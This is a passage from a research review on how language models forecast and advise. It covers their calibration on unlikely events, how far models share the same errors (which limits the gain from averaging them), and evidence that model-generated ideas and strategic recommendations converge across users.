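Yes/no questions can still test whether events to which models assign low probabilities happen as rarely as predicted. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from older models. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, and gave them news summaries. The models' probabilities below 10 percent were fairly well calibrated, and their overconfidence was mainly about events they rated as likely.

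Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found more overconfidence at low probabilities. Nel introduced KalshiBench, which uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and gave five models with no access to news 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 of the events a probability below 10 percent, averaging 5.4 percent, but 7 of them (19 percent) happened. If that average had been right, the chance of seven or more happening would have been about 0.3 percent. The model was also overconfident at high probabilities, as only 14 of the 20 events it put above 90 percent happened. The lack of recent news should have made it more cautious.

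KalshiBench's results for other models are less reliable. Nel reports that when GPT-5.2 gave a probability above 90 percent, the event happened only 34 percent of the time, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. But GPT-5.2 gave 299 of the 300 events a probability above 50 percent, even though it answered "no" to many of them. It seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer, when the prompt asked for the probability of "yes". On that reading, it was still overconfident, but much less so, since its answers were right 72 percent of the time when it claimed more than 90 percent.

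*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models including the more recent GPT-5.4, and found all of them overconfident when they answered yes/no questions about future scientific results or predicted dates. No study here has enough very unlikely events to test calibration well in the far tail. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 300 events a 1 percent chance each, about three should happen. If the true chance were three times as high, about nine would happen, so even 300 such questions would give only a rough estimate of calibration.

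### The Millennium Prize miss

Human and AI forecasters have both missed the same unlikely advance in AI. In summer 2026, Alexander reports, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's article *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

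One such miss is weak evidence against the forecasters, because an event with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20. It should still lower confidence in them somewhat. Suppose somebody was 80 percent sure that these forecasters were well calibrated about AI, and otherwise thought that events they put at 5 percent really had a 30 percent chance. The odds that the forecasters were well calibrated start at 4 to 1. The solution was six times as likely if they were too cautious, so the odds fall to 2 to 3, and confidence in them falls from 80 to 40 percent. Somebody who started 99 percent sure would still be 94 percent sure.

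Alexander's broader claim, that top forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year although their methods work well in other fields, is more convincing. Repeated errors in one direction are hard to explain as bad luck. However, the errors aren't independent, since one mistaken belief about the pace of research could cause all of them, and people looking for failures will remember the misses better than the successes. Some experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem.

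The miss was also in the opposite direction from those in Merrill and colleagues' study, where models predicted that growth would continue when it was about to stop. The forecasters of AI expected less change than occurred. The shared 5 percent doesn't show why the AI systems and humans agreed. The AI systems may have copied human opinion, or both may have reasoned from the same record of slow progress on famous problems.

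A quantile forecast would have been more informative here as well. Two forecasters who each give 5 percent for 2026 might have medians of 2028 and 2050 for the first solution. Both would get the same Brier score on the yes/no question (0.90, close to the worst possible), but someone who relied on the 2050 forecast would have been much less prepared.

### Probability and exposure

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, has a more basic objection to forecasting tournaments, which is that the probability of an event doesn't measure how much harm it would do. He first made this point with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-led the Good Judgment Project, in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013). They distinguished "binary" bets, which pay a fixed amount if something happens, from "vanilla" exposures,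 whose payoff depends on the size of the outcome. They argued that most real exposures are vanilla and that rare, extreme events affect these far more than they affect binary bets.

Taleb (2020), in *On the statistical differences between binary forecasts and real-world payoffs*, accuses decision researchers of confusing predictions of whether an event will happen with the gains or losses that result. In his example, summarized by the investment association CAIA, a trader tells a manager that the market will probably go up but has bet that it will fall. The trader is consistent. If the market has a 90 percent chance of rising 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of falling 20 percent, the average result is a loss of 1.1 percent, so betting on a fall makes sense.

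The gap is widest for fat-tailed risks, where extreme outcomes are rare but can be enormous. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a loss will exceed $1 million, and the chance that it will exceed a larger amount *x* (in millions) is 0.05 × *x*^−α. A smaller α means a fatter tail. Losses above $1 million average α/(α − 1) million dollars.

| α | Average loss if it exceeds $1 million | Contribution to the expected loss |
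|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | $75,000 |
| 1.2 | $6 million | $300,000 |
| 1.1 | $11 million | $550,000 |

A forecast of 5 percent is exactly right in all three cases, but the exposure is more than seven times as large in the last case as in the first. Distinguishing an α of 1.2 from one of 1.1 would take a very long record of disasters.

In 2022 Taleb and several co-authors called superforecasting research a masquerade that claimed to assess tail risks through sports-like tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the research had never aimed to do this. They said it set out to improve people's probability estimates, which doesn't stop anyone from also warning about systemic risks. They also argued that such estimates can carry information about the tails, which Taleb and his co-authors dispute.

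Tetlock and colleagues' reply is a fair defence of the tournaments, but a good Brier score still doesn't prove that a forecaster understands extreme risks. Asking about several thresholds can help. For example, the chances of losing more than $1 million, $10 million and $100 million would distinguish the three cases in the table. But the thresholds have to extend far enough. In the measles results, nine thresholds missed the models' worst errors. CRPS doesn't measure exposure either, because it penalizes an error of 100 cases equally whether a hospital has plenty of beds or none.

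Forecasts of the rarest disasters may have no outcomes to be scored against. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper by tournament researchers, suggests using short-term questions to track events, such as a war between great powers in the 2030s, that might lead to a catastrophe. It adds that this helps only if the events are precursors and suggest something people can do about the risk. A good record on the short-term questions can't establish either condition.

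## Do different models make the same mistakes?

The argument's fourth premise is that different models make the same mistakes. If so, an organization gains little by asking a second model or averaging the forecasts of several.

### Why averaging needs different errors

Averaging helps when one forecaster's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Krogh and Vedelsby, who studied groups of neural networks in the 1990s, worked out exactly how much. Suppose several forecasters give probabilities *p*ᵢ, their average is *p̄*, and the outcome *y* is 1 or 0. Then

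(*p̄* − *y*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²

The left side is the Brier score of the average forecast, and the right side is the forecasters' average Brier score minus their disagreement. For example, if two forecasters say 0.6 and 0.8 and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. The average forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. Each forecast is 0.1 away from 0.7, so the disagreement is 0.1² = 0.01, which equals the difference between 0.10 and 0.09.

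More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the average better. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 disagree more, but their average is still 0.7 and still scores 0.09. Although averaging them improves the score by 0.04, the individual forecasts are less accurate, scoring 0.13 on average. For this reason, Douven (2026) warns in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that such an identity can't prove that a more diverse crowd is more accurate.

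A better guide is the error correlation, which shows whether forecasters go wrong together over many questions. If *N* forecasters make equally large errors, and every pair of them has an error correlation of ρ, their average is as good as the average of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.70 therefore count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more of them barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

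| Error correlation | Three forecasters count as | Ten count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula leaves out any bias that all the forecasters share. If each forecaster's probabilities are 10 points too high on average across events, the mean of their forecasts will be too.

### Three models and 568 questions

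In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro measured this correlation for three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, using only the question and its background text. The error was the forecast minus the outcome. The correlation between GPT-4o's errors and Claude's was 0.82, and the other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. The average was 0.77, so by the formula the three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters (Spiro says about 1.3). All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

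Many of these questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the models may have known some of the answers. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models gave the true outcome a probability above 95 percent. On the other 414, the average correlation was 0.78, so the flagged questions don't explain the result. This filter misses outcomes that only one model had learned, but those would have made the models' errors less alike.

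Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that range comes from a 2014 paper on human crowds, not from the people who forecast these questions.

### Outcomes that surprise everyone

The comparison with people matters because errors can correlate even when nobody has made a mistake. If two careful forecasters give an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, both forecasts have an error of 80 points.

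On yes/no questions, this effect can be very large. Suppose every event has a 50 percent chance, and two forecasters miss that figure by independent amounts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The unpredictable outcome adds 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's error, and their own mistakes add 0.04. Only the 0.25 is common to both, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. This is higher than the correlation for Spiro's models, even though the two forecasters' mistakes are independent.

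Spiro's figures allow a rough correction. The variance of the models' errors averaged about 0.163, of which a typical pair shared about 0.125. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, so at most about 0.084 of the variance came from outcomes that a well-informed crowd couldn't foresee. Subtracting 0.084 from both figures leaves a variance of 0.079, of which 0.041 is shared, for a correlation of about 0.5. This calculation ignores leaked answers, and the result would be higher if the crowd made avoidable errors. It suggests that the models shared many mistakes, but fewer than the uncorrected correlation of 0.77 implies.

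Even a correlation of 0.5 doesn't show that the models shared opinions. Unlike the crowd, the models couldn't read the news, so all three models would have missed the same developments. A fair test would give people the same short background text, with no news, and compare each person's errors with the others'.

### Questions with settled answers

Asking about facts is another way to exclude surprises. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, they agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent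 for random choices.

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company. If this also holds for forecasts, a second model's opinion becomes less useful as models improve.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Test writers try to make wrong options tempting, and the questions that strong models still get wrong may have the most tempting ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, though some are closer to the truth than others.

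Questions that ask for a numerical estimate have no tempting wrong options. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the random variation between its answers. For the typical model, the average error accounted for 91 percent of the variance, so combining 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by only 1.7 percent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the answers had scattered evenly around the truth.

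Different models also made errors in the same direction. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this tendency, the models' average errors on each question had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Teams that mixed five similarly accurate models had 6.6 percent less error than teams of copies of a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

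Fortuna and Bertalanič say that these correlations don't show what causes them. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar text, or the questions may mislead anyone. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce correlations, but removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers changed little.

### What preference training does

Post-training is another possible cause. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* by asking models to choose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In one experiment, ten copies of a small Llama model traded on the answers in a simulated prediction market. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, the same as in the example worked out above. The market was right 68 percent of the time and a single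 copy 70 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Markets with 40 copies did no better than markets with five.

To find the cause, Begin and colleagues used Tulu 3, an open model family whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 before preference training to 0.80 after it in the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Each pair of versions differs only by this step, which is strong evidence that preference training caused the increase.

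But the experiment compares each model with copies of itself. Sharpening, which typicality bias can produce, would make the copies agree more often without changing which answer the model favours. Suppose a model picks the true answer 80 percent of the time on half the questions and 20 percent of the time on the rest. The errors of two copies then have a correlation of 0.36. Sharpening with a power of 2 changes these percentages to about 94 and 6, as in the election example, and raises the correlation to 0.78, though the model is still right half the time overall. Preference training clearly makes a model repeat itself more, but finding out whether it also makes OpenAI's models more like Google's would require comparing different companies' models before and after that training.

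Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers after post-training. The average correlation was 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten forecasters would count as 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, worked nearly as well, lowering their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. These figures may be too high for ordinary forecasting, because they come from TruthfulQA, whose questions target common human mistakes that all the models could have learned.

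### Which second model to ask

Combining a model's forecasts with those of a less accurate model can help more than combining them with those of an equally accurate one, if the less accurate model makes different mistakes. Suppose a model's errors have a variance of 1. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate model lowers the variance only to 0.95 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them with those of a worse model, whose errors have a variance of 1.3, would lower it to 0.80 if the correlation were 0.4.

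In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same research material on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. They then tested all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with no more than three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on forecasting questions, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but the best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because either could replace the other.

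Surprising outcomes can't explain these similarities, because Aitchison and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with each other, not their errors. However, they chose the best team after the outcomes were known, and they give no margins of error for differences based on 113 questions. The trained model was the second hardest to replace, which suggests that training on outcomes can make a model's forecasts more distinctive as well as more accurate.

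Larger crowds of models have had mixed results. In an early success, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 models' forecasts on 31 questions and could not distinguish their accuracy from that of 925 people. With so few questions, though, the study could have missed even a sizeable gap.

Douven later tested 15 models, without access to news, on 94 questions that had resolved after all of them finished training. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. The models had almost no information about these outcomes but still gave confident answers, and averaging couldn't remove their shared overconfidence. Douven then fitted a weight for each model on earlier questions, and the weighted forecast scored 0.241. Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights (a rank correlation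 of 0.48), while more accurate models did not. Douven sees this as evidence that the weighting exploits differences between the models. But with 15 models, a correlation of that size could be chance. Always saying 50 percent would have achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement, so the weights may have helped mainly by making the forecasts less confident.

Models can also read each other's reasoning before they answer. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read the group's forecasts and arguments, and forecast again. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked together from the same information, a logarithmic measure of their error fell by about 4 percent (p = 0.017). Three copies of one model didn't improve. This fits the idea that discussion helps only if it introduces a different view.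 But the improvement is a fragile result, because it was the only significant one in four tests and would miss the usual significance threshold after a standard correction for multiple tests.

Discussion can also create false confidence by bringing models into agreement without making them more accurate. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced the spread of their estimates by 93 percent but left their shared error almost unchanged.

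News search could make different models' mistakes either more similar or less similar. It should remove errors that models share because they missed the same events. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a search can return human forecasts of the same question, which a model can copy. Two systems that both copy the market price will share all of its errors, even if their underlying models are very different.

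### People and models on the same material

A few studies outside ordinary forecasting come closer to a fair comparison, because people and models judged the same cases. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* tested human experts and models on predicting neuroscience results. The models' predictions agreed more with each other than with the experts'. Adding a person to a team of models always improved the team's accuracy when the method took each member's confidence into account, even though the models were more accurate than the people. But the models in those teams were three sizes of Llama 2, so their predictions were likely to be similar.

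*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* used five models and found that groups of physicians and models made better diagnoses than physicians or models alone. Adding physicians would have helped much less if they had made the same mistakes as the models. An organization that already uses one model may therefore get a better second opinion from a knowledgeable person than from another model, at least on similar tasks.

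### When a better shared tool makes a group worse off

Shared advice can do harm even when it is more accurate than the advice it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

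Suppose only one of three candidates is good. A firm's own evaluator ranks the good candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm is better, ranking the good candidate first 66 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 14 percent. The table gives a firm's chance, in percent, of hiring the good candidate.

| The firm uses | The other firm uses its own evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
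|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 44.0 | 41.9 |
| The algorithm | 48.2 | 43.0 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 43 percent chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 44 percent when both use their own evaluators. If the first firm passes over the good candidate, a second firm with its own evaluator judges the remaining two independently. If it uses the same ranking instead, it also misses the good candidate unless that candidate ranked second.

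Critics of shared algorithms had mostly worried about sudden shocks that would make them all fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that shared algorithms can do harm without a shock if the firms using them compete for the same thing. The harm arises when one firm takes the algorithm's first choice and another is left with its second. This could happen to two retailers that use the same model to decide where to open their next shop, but not to two hospitals that use the same flu forecast.

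The loss in the example is small, and Robert Kleinberg (not Jon), Sinanaj and Tardos showed in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that it has a limit. When every firm chooses the advice that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible combination of advice would achieve. This holds for any number of firms, provided that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than to reverse them. The loss has no general limit if the advice can be systematically wrong, as an official future that everyone has absorbed could be.

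Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market with real CVs and job descriptions, treating their own ratings of the candidates as correct. Among firms that used language models, those that all used the same randomly chosen model hired the fewest top-rated candidates. The most successful firms each used a recent model from one of five companies. These models' judgments were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants still had fewer independent chances than there were firms. When 20 firms with randomly chosen models each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms had chosen independently and at random. Some of those rejected were probably unsuited to the job.

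## Do models offer the same ideas and strategies?

The hiring example showed that competing firms can end up worse off by following the same good advice, and something similar can happen with ideas. A forecasting question has one right answer, so forecasters who agree may all be right. But "What should we sell next?" has many good answers, and competing firms can still all come up with the same one.

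Suppose ten managers at a company each propose a new product, and each proposal has an independent 10 percent chance of being excellent. The chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the managers instead all ask a model, and it gives them the same idea with a 20 percent chance of being excellent, each manager's chance doubles but the company's falls to 20 percent.

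### How to measure the range of ideas

Researchers usually compare texts with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is

*a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

Researchers can also label the idea in each answer and calculate the effective number of ideas,

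exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of idea *i*. Ten equally common ideas count as ten. If one idea has a share of 80 percent and two others have 10 percent each, the three count as only 1.9.

Either measure can describe repeated answers from one model, answers from different models, or the work of many people who use a model, and the results can differ. For example, if a model gives every user the same ten ideas, each user has plenty to choose from, but the users together have only ten ideas.

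### Open-ended answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of answers from the same model and from different models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, 15 percent of which involved brainstorming. They then put 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, with settings that encourage varied answers. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

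Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Two answers can have a similarity above 0.8 and still express different ideas. Answers to unrelated requests score only between 0.1 and 0.2, but they differ in topic as well as in ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of their similarity probably comes from repeated ideas. Neither study collected people's answers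 to the same requests, so neither can show that models are less varied than people.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a language model label the comparisons. Some answers offered several metaphors. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 percent, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. In answers that Jiang and colleagues supplied from 43 other models, rivers appeared in 90.2 percent and weavers in 3.3 percent.

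This correction hardly makes the models look more original, since one dominant idea is less varied than two. Among the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but they point out that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. They also note that the rarer metaphors already appeared in the answers, so a better prompt might bring out more of them.

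### Asking for several answers

Their data suggest that asking for several metaphors might produce more variety. In 132 of the 750 answers, the model listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Of the 37 different metaphors in the collection, 26 appeared only in these lists.

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the user then draws one answer at random according to those probabilities. If many users instead picked the most likely answer, they might all end up with the same one.

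Asking for many answers seems to matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, which found that a plain request for many answers did better than the original verbalized-sampling prompt, also tested versions of each prompt that differed mainly in whether they asked for probabilities. With up to 100 answers, including probabilities in the plain request lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 93 to 87 percent, while including them in the verbalized-sampling prompt raised it from 76 to 78 percent. For a small Llama model, asking for probabilities improved coverage with both prompts, by about one and six percentage points.

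Changing the sampling settings may be less effective. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, which adjusts how unlikely a word fragment can be before the software rules it out, but 61 percent of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, an earlier version of *Artificial Hivemind* said this result suggested that developers would have to change how they train models. They object that min-p may not increase variety, and report that changing the prompt reliably did. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is closer to their view. It calls such methods an important part of the solution, but still argues that users shouldn't have to set them up.

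Users can therefore recover a lot of variety by asking for it. But none of these tests shows that the additional ideas are good, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that too much diversity produces random, unhelpful answers.

### Better stories that are more alike

In an experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers plot ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative and enjoyable than stories written without help, but the stories were more like one another. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the model while the group loses novelty. The review describes a similar pattern in science, citing a study of 67.9 million papers that covered researchers' use of any kind of AI, including older methods.

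*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites two other studies from 2024 with similar results. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that ideas people generated with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas brainstormed without it. Moon, Green and Kushlev found that each additional human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an additional GPT-4 essay. However, they compared many people with one model, and essays from several models might have varied more.

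The loss of variety also depends on how people receive the model's ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots written by a model in ten personas. Stories based on these plots were as varied as stories people wrote alone, and may have been slightly more varied when each writer saw one plot. This is better evidence than the similarity scores that a prompt can restore variety, because it includes a human baseline. But the researchers designed the personas and supplied the plots, so people who type the same short request into the same chatbot won't get this benefit unless somebody builds it into the chatbot.

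Nobody knows how often ordinary use of language models narrows the range of ideas. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, and mainly showed that variety can decrease.

### Business ideas

Business ideas produced with AI may be less novel than people's but more valuable and viable. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate among strategy researchers and other academics, computer scientist Jessica Hullman cites four studies in which language models' ideas were less novel and more incremental than people's. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School cites one of the same studies, by Boussioux and colleagues (2024), as evidence that people working with AI produce more valuable and more viable ideas than human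 crowds, at a fraction of the cost. Both findings can be true because a small improvement on an existing product is often easier to carry out and more certain to sell than something new.

Models can also give each manager more options while making those options less focused. In *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a randomized trial with 305 MBA students, students generated more alternatives when a language model helped them. When it also helped them formulate the problem, their alternatives were less strategically focused. The paper suggests that the model's description of the problem anchored their later search for alternatives. The introduction to the journal issue that carried the debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, describes a similar experiment by Kanis and colleagues (2026). Participants who used a model considered a strategic problem more broadly but less deeply, and their foresight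 did not improve.

These experiments measured how each person's thinking changed, not whether participants began to think more alike. To measure that, researchers would have to give many teams the same strategic problem, with and without a model, and compare proposals across teams.

### Choosing between opposed strategies

The study that gave "trendslop" its name tested models' strategic preferences directly. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, use the word for a tendency to recommend fashionable ideas over reasoned solutions. They presented models with seven pairs of opposed strategies and asked them to choose one from each pair:

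- exploring new markets or exploiting the existing business
- centralizing authority or decentralizing it
- short-term or long-term performance
- competing with other firms or collaborating with them
- radical or incremental innovation
- differentiation (a distinctive product at a higher price) or commoditization (a standard product at the lowest cost)
- automation, which replaces workers, or augmentation, which extends what they can do

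The seven systems were ChatGPT, GPT-5 accessed through OpenAI's programming interface, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. Romasanta and colleagues averaged each system's choices over 50 runs. On most pairs, nearly all the systems leaned the same way. They overwhelmingly preferred differentiation, consistently preferred augmentation, and almost always favoured the long term. The systems disagreed substantially only on exploration versus exploitation, where ChatGPT strongly favoured exploration.

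Romasanta and colleagues then tried to change ChatGPT's answers. In more than 15,000 trials, they reversed the order of the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, or promised it a reward for success. On differentiation and augmentation, no change of prompt reduced the share of "biased" answers by as much as 2 percent. On the other five pairs, the prompts typically shifted the answers by 22 percent, sometimes towards the favoured option and sometimes away from it. Most of this shift came from reversing the order of the options, which made the favoured answer 19 percent less likely.

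They also varied the company, again reporting more than 15,000 trials. The examples included technology start-ups, banks, non-profits, a traditional construction company and a Chinese firm, and the descriptions ranged from the name of the industry to a detailed account. Context raised or lowered the share of favoured answers by 11 percent on average. Detailed descriptions weakened the preferences but didn't reverse them.

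When ChatGPT could answer freely, it often recommended both options, such as differentiation and low cost. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap", because the strategies require conflicting capabilities and a firm that tries both may do neither well.

### What the forced choices show

The study is good evidence that models from several companies share a default. It is harder to say whether they give bad advice, because the questions had no right answers. Fortune (2026) reported that the models chose buzzwords over the guidance that best fitted the scenario, but the experiment didn't establish which guidance fitted best.

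Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split between the options as neutral. But a model with only a slight preference could choose the same option every time, just as 100 writers who each give an outcome a 60 percent chance would all predict it. An even split might also be the wrong baseline, because only one firm in a market can have the lowest costs, and differentiation may suit most of the others. Romasanta and colleagues name Walmart and Costco as companies that succeeded through low costs, but two successes don't show how often that strategy works.

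Suppose differentiation is the better of two strategies for 70 percent of the companies that ask. A model with no information about a company does best by recommending differentiation every time, which is right 70 percent of the time, while choosing at random is right only half the time. The test of good advice is whether the model switches when it is given details showing that a company belongs to the other 30 percent. If it never switches, those companies always get the wrong answer. If it switches for half of them and still recommends differentiation to all the companies it suits, it will be right 85 percent of the time.

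The trials that varied the company come closest to this test, and the small average shift is a bad sign. But you can't tell whether a firm should cut costs or differentiate just from knowing that it is a bank or a construction company. A better test would use cases where specialists agree on the right option, with each option right in half of them.

The effect of option order is the most damaging result, because the order of two options doesn't affect which one suits a company. It also suggests that some of the apparent preferences depended on which option came first, unless the original 50 runs used both orders equally often.

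A full conversation would probably be less one-sided than these choices, because managers can describe their costs and rivals, argue with the answer and ask for the case against it. When ChatGPT didn't have to choose, it often gave a hybrid answer that included both sides, much as models hedge towards the middle in their forecasts. But "do both" is also a standard answer if a manager gets it on every question.

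Companies also wouldn't become identical if they all followed the advice to differentiate, because two firms can stand out in entirely different ways. They would become more alike if both then asked a model how to stand out and received the same suggestion. The trendslop study didn't test for this, but the iPhone-case descriptions in *Artificial Hivemind* suggest that it could happen.

### The argument for contrarian theories

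Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that the problem is more fundamental than a bad default. In their view, AI makes predictions from data while people can reason from theories, and new ventures depend on the second ability. A model learns what people have already said and done. But a venture is most valuable when its founders believe something that most people don't, because a widely shared belief would already have attracted competitors. The existing data may even be evidence against that belief, a gap Felin and Holweg call a "data–belief asymmetry". Their main example is powered flight, whose inventors used a causal theory of how it could work to choose experiments that produced the missing data.

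Another of their examples, which Felin repeats in the 2026 debate, is a hypothetical language model trained on all the scientific texts available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. Felin says the model, if asked about Galileo, would call the theory delusional because most of its training text would describe it that way.

This may be right about the model's default answer. But the texts of 1633 would also have included the arguments of Galileo and Copernicus, and a model can reproduce a minority view when prompted to, as the experiments on medical claims showed. It is harder to say whether the model could judge that the minority was right, or whether it could have invented the theory if nobody had published it. Felin's essay cites real models trained only on older text, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946, and says that they merely reproduce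 the dominant beliefs of their time, but it gives no measurements to support this.

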